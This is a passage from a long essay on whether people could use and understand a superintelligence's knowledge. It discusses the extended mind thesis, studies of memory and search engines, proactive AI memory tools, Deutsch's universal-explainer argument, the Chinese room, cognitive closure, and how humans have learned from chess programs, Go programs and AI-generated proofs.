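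Learning also reorganises what a person already knows. Hirsch describes the psychologist Thomas Landauer's model of how children learn vocabulary, in which each new encounter with a word also adjusts the meanings of related words the child has met before. Adding a book to a library doesn't change the other books. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* draws the same contrast for AI agents, which mostly save notes and look them up by similarity. It proves that an agent with only this kind of memory cannot apply an abstract rule to a case that resembles nothing in its store. The theorem is about software, but it makes precise the objection that looking things up is not learning.

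Thompson, who is otherwise enthusiastic about search engines, accepts part of the objection for this reason. People often solve a hard problem in the shower or on a walk after studying it for a long time, and they can't have such an insight about material they have never learned. He is less worried about everyday forgetting, because people seem to remember what interests them. In a 1979 experiment he cites, baseball fans recalled much more of an invented half-inning than other people did. The fans cared more about baseball, but they also knew more about it. Chase and Simon's random boards suggest that this knowledge explains much of the difference, since the master presumably cared about chess just as much when the pieces made no sense.

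### Otto's notebook

The best-known reply rejects the assumption that knowledge has to be in the head. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Most people would call the turning part of the player's thinking if a brain implant did it, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

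Clark and Chalmers then apply this reasoning to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. According to Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis, Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry played the same part in his life as Inga's memory played in hers.

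Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. When the notebook has relevant information, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get the information easily, and he accepts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason. They are less sure that this last feature is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs without noticing.

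Otto's link to his notebook is slow, but Clark and Chalmers do not think that matters. They imagine a friend of Inga's, Lucy, whose brain has only a low-bandwidth connection to her memories. Lucy would be less efficient, but she would still believe the address as long as she could retrieve it. Otto also needs very little information, which supports their view. Manhattan has roughly 200 numbered streets, so specifying the right one takes less than 8 bits, which even a slow reader can take in within a second or two.

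The philosopher Brie Gertler, who criticises the argument, considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about processes like the Tetris player's. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to both. In a 2001 paper and in a chapter of the collection *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010), they argue that connecting something to a thinking system does not make it part of that system. They joke that Clark would have to say a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also hold that ink on a page has meaning only because people have agreed on one, while brain states have meaning in their own right. Clark replied that people can picture a Venn diagram in their heads, and that its meaning is as conventional as that of ink.

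Robert Rupert argued that we can explain everything Otto does equally well, and more simply, by saying that his mind is in his head and makes heavy use of a notebook. In his 2009 book, Rupert identifies the mind with the lasting set of mechanisms that a person brings to one task after another, whereas notebooks and calculators come and go. He also pointed out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better if they produced the words themselves, and old associations interfere with new ones.

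Some defenders welcome these differences. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theory, in which outside stores are valuable because they do what brains do badly, so they need not resemble inner memory. This is a fair answer to Rupert's point about quirks, but not to the objection that a store can be usefully connected to a mind without being part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that philosophers have contested this boundary since the earliest responses to the theory.

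The dispute matters less for assimilation than it seems to, because Clark and Chalmers's thesis could greatly enlarge what a person believes without adding to what the person understands. Suppose they are right about Otto. He wrote every entry in his notebook, so each has been through his head, whereas the owner of the Riemann proof has never read most of its lines. If a belief requires conscious acceptance at some point, the owner doesn't believe those unread lines. If it doesn't, an owner who trusts Lean and can search the files quickly might count as believing all 17 million lines, but still couldn't explain why the theorem is true. Clark and Chalmers themselves expected that the Internet would usually not count as part of anyone's beliefs.

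### What people remember when a store is at hand

If people stop learning what they can look up, a larger store could leave them with less knowledge for forming questions. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested whether people do this in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). Wegner had earlier studied couples who divide the work of remembering, so that one partner knows the birthdays and the other the bills. He called this transactive memory, and Sparrow's team asked whether people treat computers the same way.

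In one experiment, people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who expected it to save them. In another, people saved statements in named folders, and they remembered the folders better than the statements. In a third, people tried hard trivia questions and then named the ink colours of words. They were slower with computer-related words, which suggested that the questions had made them think of looking up the answers.

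These results have held up unevenly. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the ink-colour experiment with many more people, as part of a project to replicate social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and did not find the effect. Studies of saved and erased information have been more favourable. Joanna Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well, but only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. Storm and Sean Stone (2015) found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second. The 2011 study suggests that people memorise more of what they expect to lose. It is weaker support for Klein and Klein's view that it was an early sign of the damage AI systems could do by taking over reasoning as well as recall.

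People may also misjudge how much they know. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). One group searched the Internet for answers to questions such as how a zip works, and another did not. Both then rated how well they could explain answers to unrelated questions that neither had looked up. The searchers rated themselves higher, even when the other group had read the same explanations and even when the search had turned up nothing useful. They also chose pictures of more active brains to represent their own, which suggests that they were rating what was in their own heads, not what they could look up. In a 2021 paper, Adrian Ward found that people who had used Google in a quiz expected to do better on a later quiz without it than people who had not.

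These experiments strengthen the library objection, because asking a good question depends on noticing a gap in one's knowledge, and access to a search engine seems to make gaps harder to notice. But the distortion was in people's confidence, which might become more accurate once they had to explain something and failed.

Even with a clear question and a complete record, people may miss part of the answer. In *Supporting Human Memory by Reconstructing Personal Episodic Narratives from Digital Traces* (2020), people tried to list the times they had eaten out in the previous month, either from memory or by going through their own messages, calendars and payments. In all but two cases, a program that combined these records found more of the outings than the person did. But it also made mistakes, and about a third of the outings it listed for two users were wrong.

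### The abacus and the calculator

People retain knowledge from using some external tools. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes complementary tools from competitive ones. People who practise with a complementary tool can eventually do without it by using a mental copy. A competitive tool makes people more capable only while they have it.

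His examples include the abacus and the mechanical calculator. On a Japanese abacus, each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 7 to 8, the user starts with 8 in the units column, which is the five-bead and three ones. There aren't enough beads left to add 7, so the user adds 10 by moving one bead in the next column, and takes away 3 by clearing the ones. The beads now show 15. After a few thousand sums like this, the user knows without thinking that adding 7 is the same as adding 10 and removing 3, and can move the beads in their head. On a calculator, the user presses four keys and reads 15, but learns nothing about how 7 relates to 10.

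A mental abacus holds less than a wooden one. Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) studied expert users and found that they can accurately picture only three or four columns, which is close to Cowan's limit, while a wooden abacus can have twenty. A practised user can calculate faster and without the device, but may still want it for long sums.

Krakauer's contrast is a classification, not an experimental finding, and the same device can fall on either side of it. A child who works out a sum and then checks it on a calculator is using the calculator to learn. A reader who tries to guess the next step of a proof before looking it up is building knowledge that will improve their next question. Used this way, external stores gradually teach the knowledge that, according to the library objection, a reader must already have to use them. But the learning still happens at the human rate, and a mental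 copy of a tool has to fit in a human head, so nobody could practise with the full Riemann proof until they no longer needed the files.

### A store that offers items unasked

Ordinary AI memory retrieves information only in response to a question. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a typical design in *ChatGPT, extended*, which they used to build a chatbot that answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of Clark's publications into 7,931 paragraphs and converted each into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The program converts a user's question in the same way, finds the 20 closest paragraphs and passes them to a language model along with the question. Users therefore don't have to guess Clark's exact words.

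Engramme wants to remove that step. The neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman and the computer scientist Spandan Madan founded the company, which Harvard IQSS's *Memorious* (2025) describes under its earlier name. It launched publicly in March 2026 and was soon in talks to raise about $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Harvard's Kreiman Seeks $100 Million to Build AI Memory Tech* (2026). Engramme promises "searchless, promptless recall". Its software processes a user's emails, meeting transcripts, photos and documents, and follows what the user is doing. In the Harvard Independent interview *Harvard's Gabriel Kreiman Thinks Artificial Intelligence Can Fix What the Brain Gets Wrong*, Kreiman said that someone writing a paper might see an article they read three years earlier, and someone on a call with an old friend might see what they last talked about. For now the reminders appear on a phone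 or smart glasses, though Kreiman would eventually like to put them directly into the brain.

*Memory Is Not Search* explains why the company thinks a better search engine would not be enough. People have many useful memories that they no longer know they have, so they never think to search for them. The paper calls these the dark matter of memory. Memories also often connect things that have no obvious similarity, such as shocking news and the room where one heard it. A program that ranks documents by similarity of meaning would miss that connection.

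The paper considers a rival approach in which a program guesses a query from what the user is doing, runs an ordinary search, and shows the result only if it looks useful. It accepts this as a feasible baseline that deserves rigorous comparison. In the paper's own figures, an ordinary search agent scored 0.64 on a test with histories of ten million tokens, or several million words, the same as the best specialised memory system. But that test consists of explicit questions, so it can't show which approach is better at bringing up memories unasked. Which approach is better hardly matters for the library objection, because the user asks nothing in either case.

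Early results for unprompted recall are mixed. *MemCog* (2026) describes a chatbot memory that found 60 percent of the relevant memories within its first five suggestions. Human judges considered 91 percent of its suggestions appropriate. Without instructions to look for useful memories unprompted, it found only 45 percent of the relevant ones.

Timing is a separate problem. *MemoProAgent* (2026) varies which memory reaches an assistant and when, because an assistant can get either one wrong. *PASK* (2026) treats the detection of an unstated need as the defining ability of such systems. Good timing is essential because people do one thing at a time, so a reminder that arrives in the middle of a difficult thought must interrupt it or wait. A store that offered everything relevant would soon recreate the overload it was meant to relieve. *REMORA* (2026) is more cautious and answers only when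 someone asks. Ten people with memory difficulties have tried it in short staged conversations, which is too few to say how well it works.

Such a system must also keep almost everything. Adler and Zehavi (2026) point out in *Storage Is Not Memory* that a program cannot recover details it discarded before anyone knew they would matter. Engramme's paper estimates that a lifetime of documents and media, including continuous video and sound, would take up 700,000 to 2.1 million gigabytes, roughly 200,000 to 500,000 times the 4 gigabytes that Zheng and Meister allow for a century of learning. However good the software was, the owner could therefore take in only a tiny fraction of the record, and whatever chose that fraction would strongly influence what the owner thought about.

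This kind of store would still contain only a person's own past. According to Engramme's paper, if someone never knew who the prime minister of Cambodia was, that fact is not part of their record. The product could be valuable for keeping people from losing what they once took in, but a superintelligence's output would be new to them. A more ambitious assistant might search that output and offer, say, one lemma from the Riemann proof to someone stuck on a related problem. A number theorist might see at once how to use the lemma, but most people would still not understand it, just as the encyclopedia entry on planets is no easier to follow when it appears unprompted.

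The recipient also could not simply trust the suggestion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that Otto can accept what is in his notebook automatically, but that people should not do the same with a language model's output, because it is often wrong. It therefore describes a model used well as "consulted, not extended". The paper prefers the term AI extenders, which does not require automatic acceptance, and warns that people could come to depend on such systems or that others could use them for manipulation. Checking a suggestion, like understanding it, takes knowledge that the suggestion doesn't supply. A formal proof is an exception, since a program can check it.

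Clark is more hopeful. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that AI continues a long history of doing so. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core", meaning the brain. He expects personalised AI to make this routine. But the brain must already know something relevant for outside information to be integrated with it, as Hirsch also said about looking things up.

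### Which premises survive

All three premises hold for a passive store, such as a shelf of books or a searchable archive. It provides nothing until someone asks, and although search by meaning has made it easier to ask well, the asker still has to notice that there is a question and know enough to recognise the answer. But the conclusion is too strong. A larger store helps only people who can question it, but it can help them a great deal, and they may learn enough from it to ask better questions. Whether this makes them more intelligent or only better equipped depends on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

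An active store can retrieve an item without waiting for its owner to ask, because software can form the question or do without one. Two premises therefore fail: that retrieval takes a good question from the person, and that a good question takes knowledge in the person's head. The person still needs that knowledge to understand the item and, unless a program can do it, to check it. An active store can thus bring people everything they already know enough to use, but they would have to learn more before they could use the rest.

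## What more time and memory alone would let a person understand

With unlimited time and paper, a person might be able to understand everything a superintelligence does, in which case the two would differ only in resources. Or some of its ideas might be impossible for a person to understand however long they studied, in which case the two would differ in kind.

### Deutsch's argument

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, argues that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can. He says they are limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can supply more of both.

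His first premise comes from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other, given that machine's table on its tape. A computer with this ability is called universal, and with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can.

The second premise is that thinking is a kind of computation and that the brain is universal too. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk with pencil and paper, so a person can carry out its rules. A universal machine needs an unlimited tape and a brain is finite, but a person can add paper as needed. In an essay excerpted by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch calls universality a deep property of the laws of physics, because it allows a computer to emulate whatever physical objects do. A superintelligence would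 be a physical object, so with enough time and paper, a person could work through its program by hand.

Deutsch also needs the premise that people can create and follow any explanation. He calls such a mind a universal explainer. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, and that every thinking being must do the same. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if Rees means brains are too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper already do. He argues that any other limit would mean that part of the world has no explanation, a claim he considers "tantamount to an appeal to the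 supernatural".

If these premises hold, people differ from any other mind only in speed and memory. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could increase a brain's speed and memory so easily.

The reply to Rees is the weakest step, because a fact could have a natural explanation that some minds can follow and human minds can't. Quantum theory explains the atoms in a chimpanzee's body, whether or not the chimpanzee can learn it. So Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that people have no such limit. He points out that universality tends to arrive in a single jump. No computer can compute more than a universal one, and he suspects that the same is true of explainers and that humans have already made the jump.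 But mathematicians can define a universal computer exactly and prove that one exists, and nobody has done either for a universal explainer. Deutsch presents his claims about explainers and humans as a guess and a tentative assumption.

### Following every rule and understanding nothing

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used a thought experiment to attack the claim that a computer with the right program understands stories. The experiment separates running a program from understanding what it is about. One program of the time could answer questions about stories set in restaurants. Given a story in which a man stormed out without paying because his hamburger was burned to a crisp, it could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger.

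Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a story, some background material and a list of questions, all in Chinese. He uses rules written in English to match the symbols by their shapes and passes symbols back out. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story involves a hamburger.

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises all of it and does every step in his head. This directly tests what extra memory can achieve. Searle argued that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese, even with perfect recall of everything the system contained.

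Philosophers still disagree about what Searle's Chinese room proves about computers, but many of his opponents accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Some hold that running the program creates a second mind that does understand Chinese. David Cole imagines people outside the room asking "How tall are you?" in Chinese. The reply would not give the man's height, because the beliefs and memories behind it would come from the program.

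Their concession matters for assimilation because, if these critics are right, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would host a mind that understood, but would understand nothing themselves. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch argues that people can think whatever an AGI can because any universal computer can emulate any other. The Chinese room shows that this doesn't follow if thinking includes understanding. Deutsch has an answer, since he reserves "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and blindly following rules isn't one of them. But his case then depends mainly on the claim that people are universal explainers, rather than on the universality of computers.

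A few philosophers think the man might come to understand Chinese. Tim Crane suggests that if he went out and acted among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols mean. That seems right, but memorising the rule book would not have been enough. He would be learning Chinese as any student does, by connecting new words to things he already knows.

The man would also be extremely slow. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. At one operation a second, he would need over 6,000 years to produce the first one. Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin holds that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy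 adds that if people met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, this would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. Maudlin has the better case, because someone who takes forty years to understand a proof does understand it in the end, although it may be too late to use it.

### A dog, a bonobo and a colony of ants

People who think superintelligence could differ in kind from human intelligence often compare humans with other animals. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge imagines a dog's mind that gains no human insight from a thousand years of high-speed thought, which is an argument that extra time alone would not be enough. He adds in passing that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

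Deutsch could accept all of this. He told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get out. He thinks the dog lacks the program. He also thinks someone could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he considers this highly immoral. So Vinge and Deutsch agree that more time wouldn't help the dog and that rewiring might. They disagree about whether people could ever be in the dog's position. Deutsch thinks they couldn't, because they already have the program that matters. The dog example shows that there is at least one threshold between minds, but it doesn't show whether there is another above humans.

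In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, Serruya uses bonobos to argue that extra input and output would not change how a brain processes information. Bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, so they exchange information with the world at about the same rate, but their brains are organised differently. Serruya concludes that a bonobo with a perfect brain implant "remains a bonobo", just as adding ports to a computer doesn't change its processor.

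This is a good argument that a faster connection alone wouldn't make anyone more intelligent. Comparing bonobos with humans comes close to a natural experiment, although the two species differ in so many ways that it can't show which difference matters. Deutsch would again agree about the bonobo but deny that the lesson applies to people. He likes to quote a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I". A pencil helped Einstein greatly with physics but wouldn't help a bonobo, so tools can extend a mind that already has the right organisation. The comparison doesn't settle whether the human mind is organised well enough to understand every idea.

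In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans. Unlike the dog and the bonobo, these ants have someone trying to teach them. In one memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus leaves the ants helpless. In another, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed anteaters on enormous farms, and the ants can't object because they have no concept of a farm. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want from travel near the speed of light if they could understand it.

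Even good, well-meaning teachers can't help a pupil who can't form the necessary concepts. Conitzer, a computer scientist, assumes without argument that the ants are such pupils. He says he can't give a direct example of an option no human could have thought of, because he is human himself. The memoirs show what it would be like to be unable to form such concepts, but leave open whether people are in that position. Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident that they aren't. He also assumes that people keep roughly the brains they have now, whereas Deutsch allows them any amount of added hardware, so the two disagree partly about how much help people may have.

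Deutsch would say that ants, unlike people, can't create explanations at all. He and Conitzer also disagree about quantum physics. Conitzer suggests that it may lie near the limit of human comprehension, since physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century. Deutsch thinks the many-worlds interpretation already explains it. That interpretation holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, but other physicists reject it. Their long disagreement could mean that human minds are near a limit, or only that the question is hard.

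### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn defines this kind of limit in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are just as real. McGinn's account answers the charge of supernaturalism, because he assumes that everything in question has a natural explanation and asks only who can understand it.

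McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the idea of an atom, because it has never perceived one, and so physics would puzzle it forever. With more memory and time, it could only store more perceptions and rearrange them. Human minds aren't limited in that way, but McGinn points out that they must work on some principles, and nothing guarantees that those principles can solve every problem people can pose.

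McGinn's proposed example is consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain why people have experiences, but introspection reveals only the experiences, not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a complete theory of how brains produce experience would presumably explain what it is like to be a bat and find one's way by echoes, yet people seemingly can't form a concept of that experience without being bats. He concedes that the long failure to solve the problem suggests, but doesn't prove, that it is insoluble.

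Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn fails to distinguish two possibilities. People might be unable to represent the truth, and so could never state the correct theory, or they might state it correctly but never find that it makes sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, which is largely bafflement, supports only the second possibility. Conversely, someone can have an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and be wrong about the solar system.

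People might be able to use a superintelligence's theories without understanding them, as with the Riemann proof, but they might never see why the theories were true. Physicists who calculate confidently with quantum mechanics but disagree about what it means may already be in a similar position.

Deutsch generally answers claims of closure by saying that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why. He told Patel that mathematicians did this when they proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them. Even if the laws of physics included a function that no procedure can compute, he argued, people could still understand its properties. His demand for an explanation is reasonable. Rees doesn't meet it because he only speculates, while McGinn at least tries to meet it for one problem. Deutsch also concedes that no experiment could refute his view,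 so neither side can expect a decisive test.

### A trillion steps

Suppose that Deutsch is right and people can follow any explanation. Some explanations might still be very long. If one took 10¹² steps and a person followed one step a second without sleeping, it would take

10¹² seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds a year ≈ 32,000 years

That is a limit in practice, whereas a limit in principle would remain however much time and memory a person had. Vlerick and Boudry count only limits in principle as closure, and Deutsch likewise separates a shortage of time or memory from a lack of computational capacity. The distinction is sound, but a person with eighty years to live fails to understand the explanation in either case. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that quantitative limits restrict which theories people can entertain, and so amount to qualitative limits.

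A computer that takes a billion steps a second would finish in 17 minutes, but the person still wouldn't have followed the explanation. If the steps could run in parallel, eight billion people would need about two minutes, but each would see only 125 of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

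People can do much better if the explanation has a shorter version. Adding up all the whole numbers from one to a trillion takes a trillion steps if one does it in order. But the first and last numbers add up to a trillion and one, and so do the second and the second-last. There are half a trillion such pairs, so the total is

½ × 10¹² × (10¹² + 1) = 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000

A child can follow this in a minute, and will understand the answer better than someone who has done all the additions. A commenter in the Deutsch discussion gives a more extreme example, a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function that has more digits than the universe has atoms. Nobody could write it out, but the rule that defines it fits on three lines, and a student can use that rule to prove that the number is odd.

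*What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, by Wolfram, bases a general account of minds on this contrast. Many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. But every such process contains what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, where some regularity allows a shortcut. He argues that brains survive by exploiting these pockets and that science progresses by finding more of them. A concept is a compressed description. For example, the word "rock" covers countless different images and lets people ignore most of their differences.

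Concepts can greatly shorten a long explanation if they build on one another. If each idea stands for ten smaller ones, over six layers, a trillion steps become a million, which take about 280 hours to read at one a second, or seven weeks of full-time work. This works only if the same ideas keep recurring. If every group of ten steps were different, the reader would have to learn a hundred billion ideas for the first layer alone. The shorter version also has to use concepts that the reader has or can learn, unlike a compressed computer file, which is shorter than the original but much harder to read.

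Some theorems that fit on a page have no proof short enough for anyone to read in a lifetime. This is because, for consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement. If there were one, a computer could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this. Kurt Gödel found in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter, so new ideas can sometimes make a proof short enough to read when more time and paper wouldn't be enough.

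If a problem has no shortcut, a superintelligence has to go through every step too. It may get the answer much sooner, but it has no deeper explanation that people are missing. People fall behind in understanding when a shortcut depends on concepts they don't have. Wolfram estimates that human languages have about 30,000 common words each, while today's neural networks can contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name. Many of these may be useless outside the network that formed them. But a bigger brain might hold more of the useful ones in mind at once, and people might not be able to follow an idea that combined a thousand of them, even if they could learn each one separately.

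Sometimes a person can't follow an explanation only because they lack the intermediate concepts. Another commenter on Deutsch doubts he could have explained to his kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for the physics of semiconductors. He could have taught the child to manipulate the symbols of logic, but the child would have had no idea why he was doing it. He thinks he could probably have followed the explanation by early high school, with some extra effort. Reaching that point took about ten years of lessons, in an order other people had already worked out.

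## Using and understanding what machines have found

Nobody has yet developed a course to teach most of what machines have discovered. Programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. People have learned some of what the machines found in all three fields, with very different amounts of effort.

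### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters. *PNAS* published the study in 2025.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers before it evaluates the position and suggests moves. The researchers treated a concept as a direction among these numbers, much as north-east is a direction on a map. The further a position lies in that direction, the more of the concept it contains. To find one, they took a position where AlphaZero had considered both a good line of play and a worse one, and searched for a direction v such that

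v · z(good) ≥ v · z(worse)

at each step, where z is the list of numbers for the position each line had reached. They favoured directions that used few of the numbers, since a simple direction is more likely to be a single idea.

Many directions in a network would mean nothing to a chess player, so the researchers filtered the ones they found. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had not yet learned it, on positions that showed the concept strongly. They kept the concept if this student then chose the finished program's moves more often in other positions of the same kind. To test for novelty, they extracted the main patterns in the network's numbers for human games and for AlphaZero's own games. They kept concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the AlphaZero patterns than from the human ones.

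Four top grandmasters each chose moves in a set of positions, then went through the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. One player found AlphaZero's move in none of the first positions and in 42 percent of the new ones. The others rose from 33 to 58 percent, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44.

All four players improved, but each round had only 12 to 16 positions, so the rise from 38 to 44 percent amounts to one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so part of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The study also did not measure whether the players went on to win more tournament games.

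The lessons contained no verbal explanations, so the grandmasters had to work out each idea from examples, which is presumably much easier for someone who already knows thousands of chess patterns. The filter had also removed anything the student network couldn't learn from a few examples, so the study didn't test whether people could learn those ideas.

People may still have a lot to learn from chess networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, or they may store the familiar ones in a form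 that is harder to read.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals had no such course. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. By the end of 2017, players could run open-source programs at home that estimated the winning chances of each possible move.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the winning chances after each move with those after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier ones had been.

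Shin and colleagues found that Go players had improved at moves 21 to 60 as well as in the opening, where they could have memorised the program's usual moves. After about move 20, a position is usually one that neither player has ever seen, so the later improvement suggests that players had learned something general enough to apply to new positions. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 professional moves and found the largest gains early in the game, some of which memorisation could explain. They also found that younger players improved more than older ones.

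In these studies, a program similar to the one the players learned from also scores their play, so players who merely copied its style would score well. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), checked a similar measure against the results of games between humans. Across almost a million moves, the average gap between the human's move and the program's choice was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between moves, as expected when each game has so many, but it shows that the measure tracks something that helps people beat each other.

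The best humans remain far weaker than the best Go programs, with one odd exception. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then to surround the ring and capture it before KataGo detected the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Finding the trick took a great deal of computation, but a good player could learn it because it can be described in one sentence.

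### From an AI's proof to a human explanation

Mathematicians usually come to understand an AI's proof by rewriting it. Three results from autumn 2026 went through this process unusually fast.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of random 0s and 1s. It implies that, for most strings, a quantum computer can't answer such a question with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. The conjecture itself is about polynomials, such as this example from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026):

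f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is 0 or 1. The influence of a variable is the change in f when it flips, squared and averaged over all the inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. x₃ has an influence of only 0.01, and x₁ has an influence of 0.02, because x₁ matters only when x₂ is 1. According to the conjecture, a polynomial that stays between 0 and 1, has low degree and varies a fair amount must have at least one fairly influential variable, however many variables there are. If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter.

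Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in the late 2000s. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, ran a non-public Anthropic model on it and had a complete proof during the third day. The proof passed a check in the proof assistant Lean. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the full proof and wrote a shorter exposition for experts. Their exposition was available two days after PSI announced the proof on 6 November, and PSI had told Aaronson of the result only several weeks earlier. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson admits that he does not yet understand the solution and is no longer an expert on the problem.

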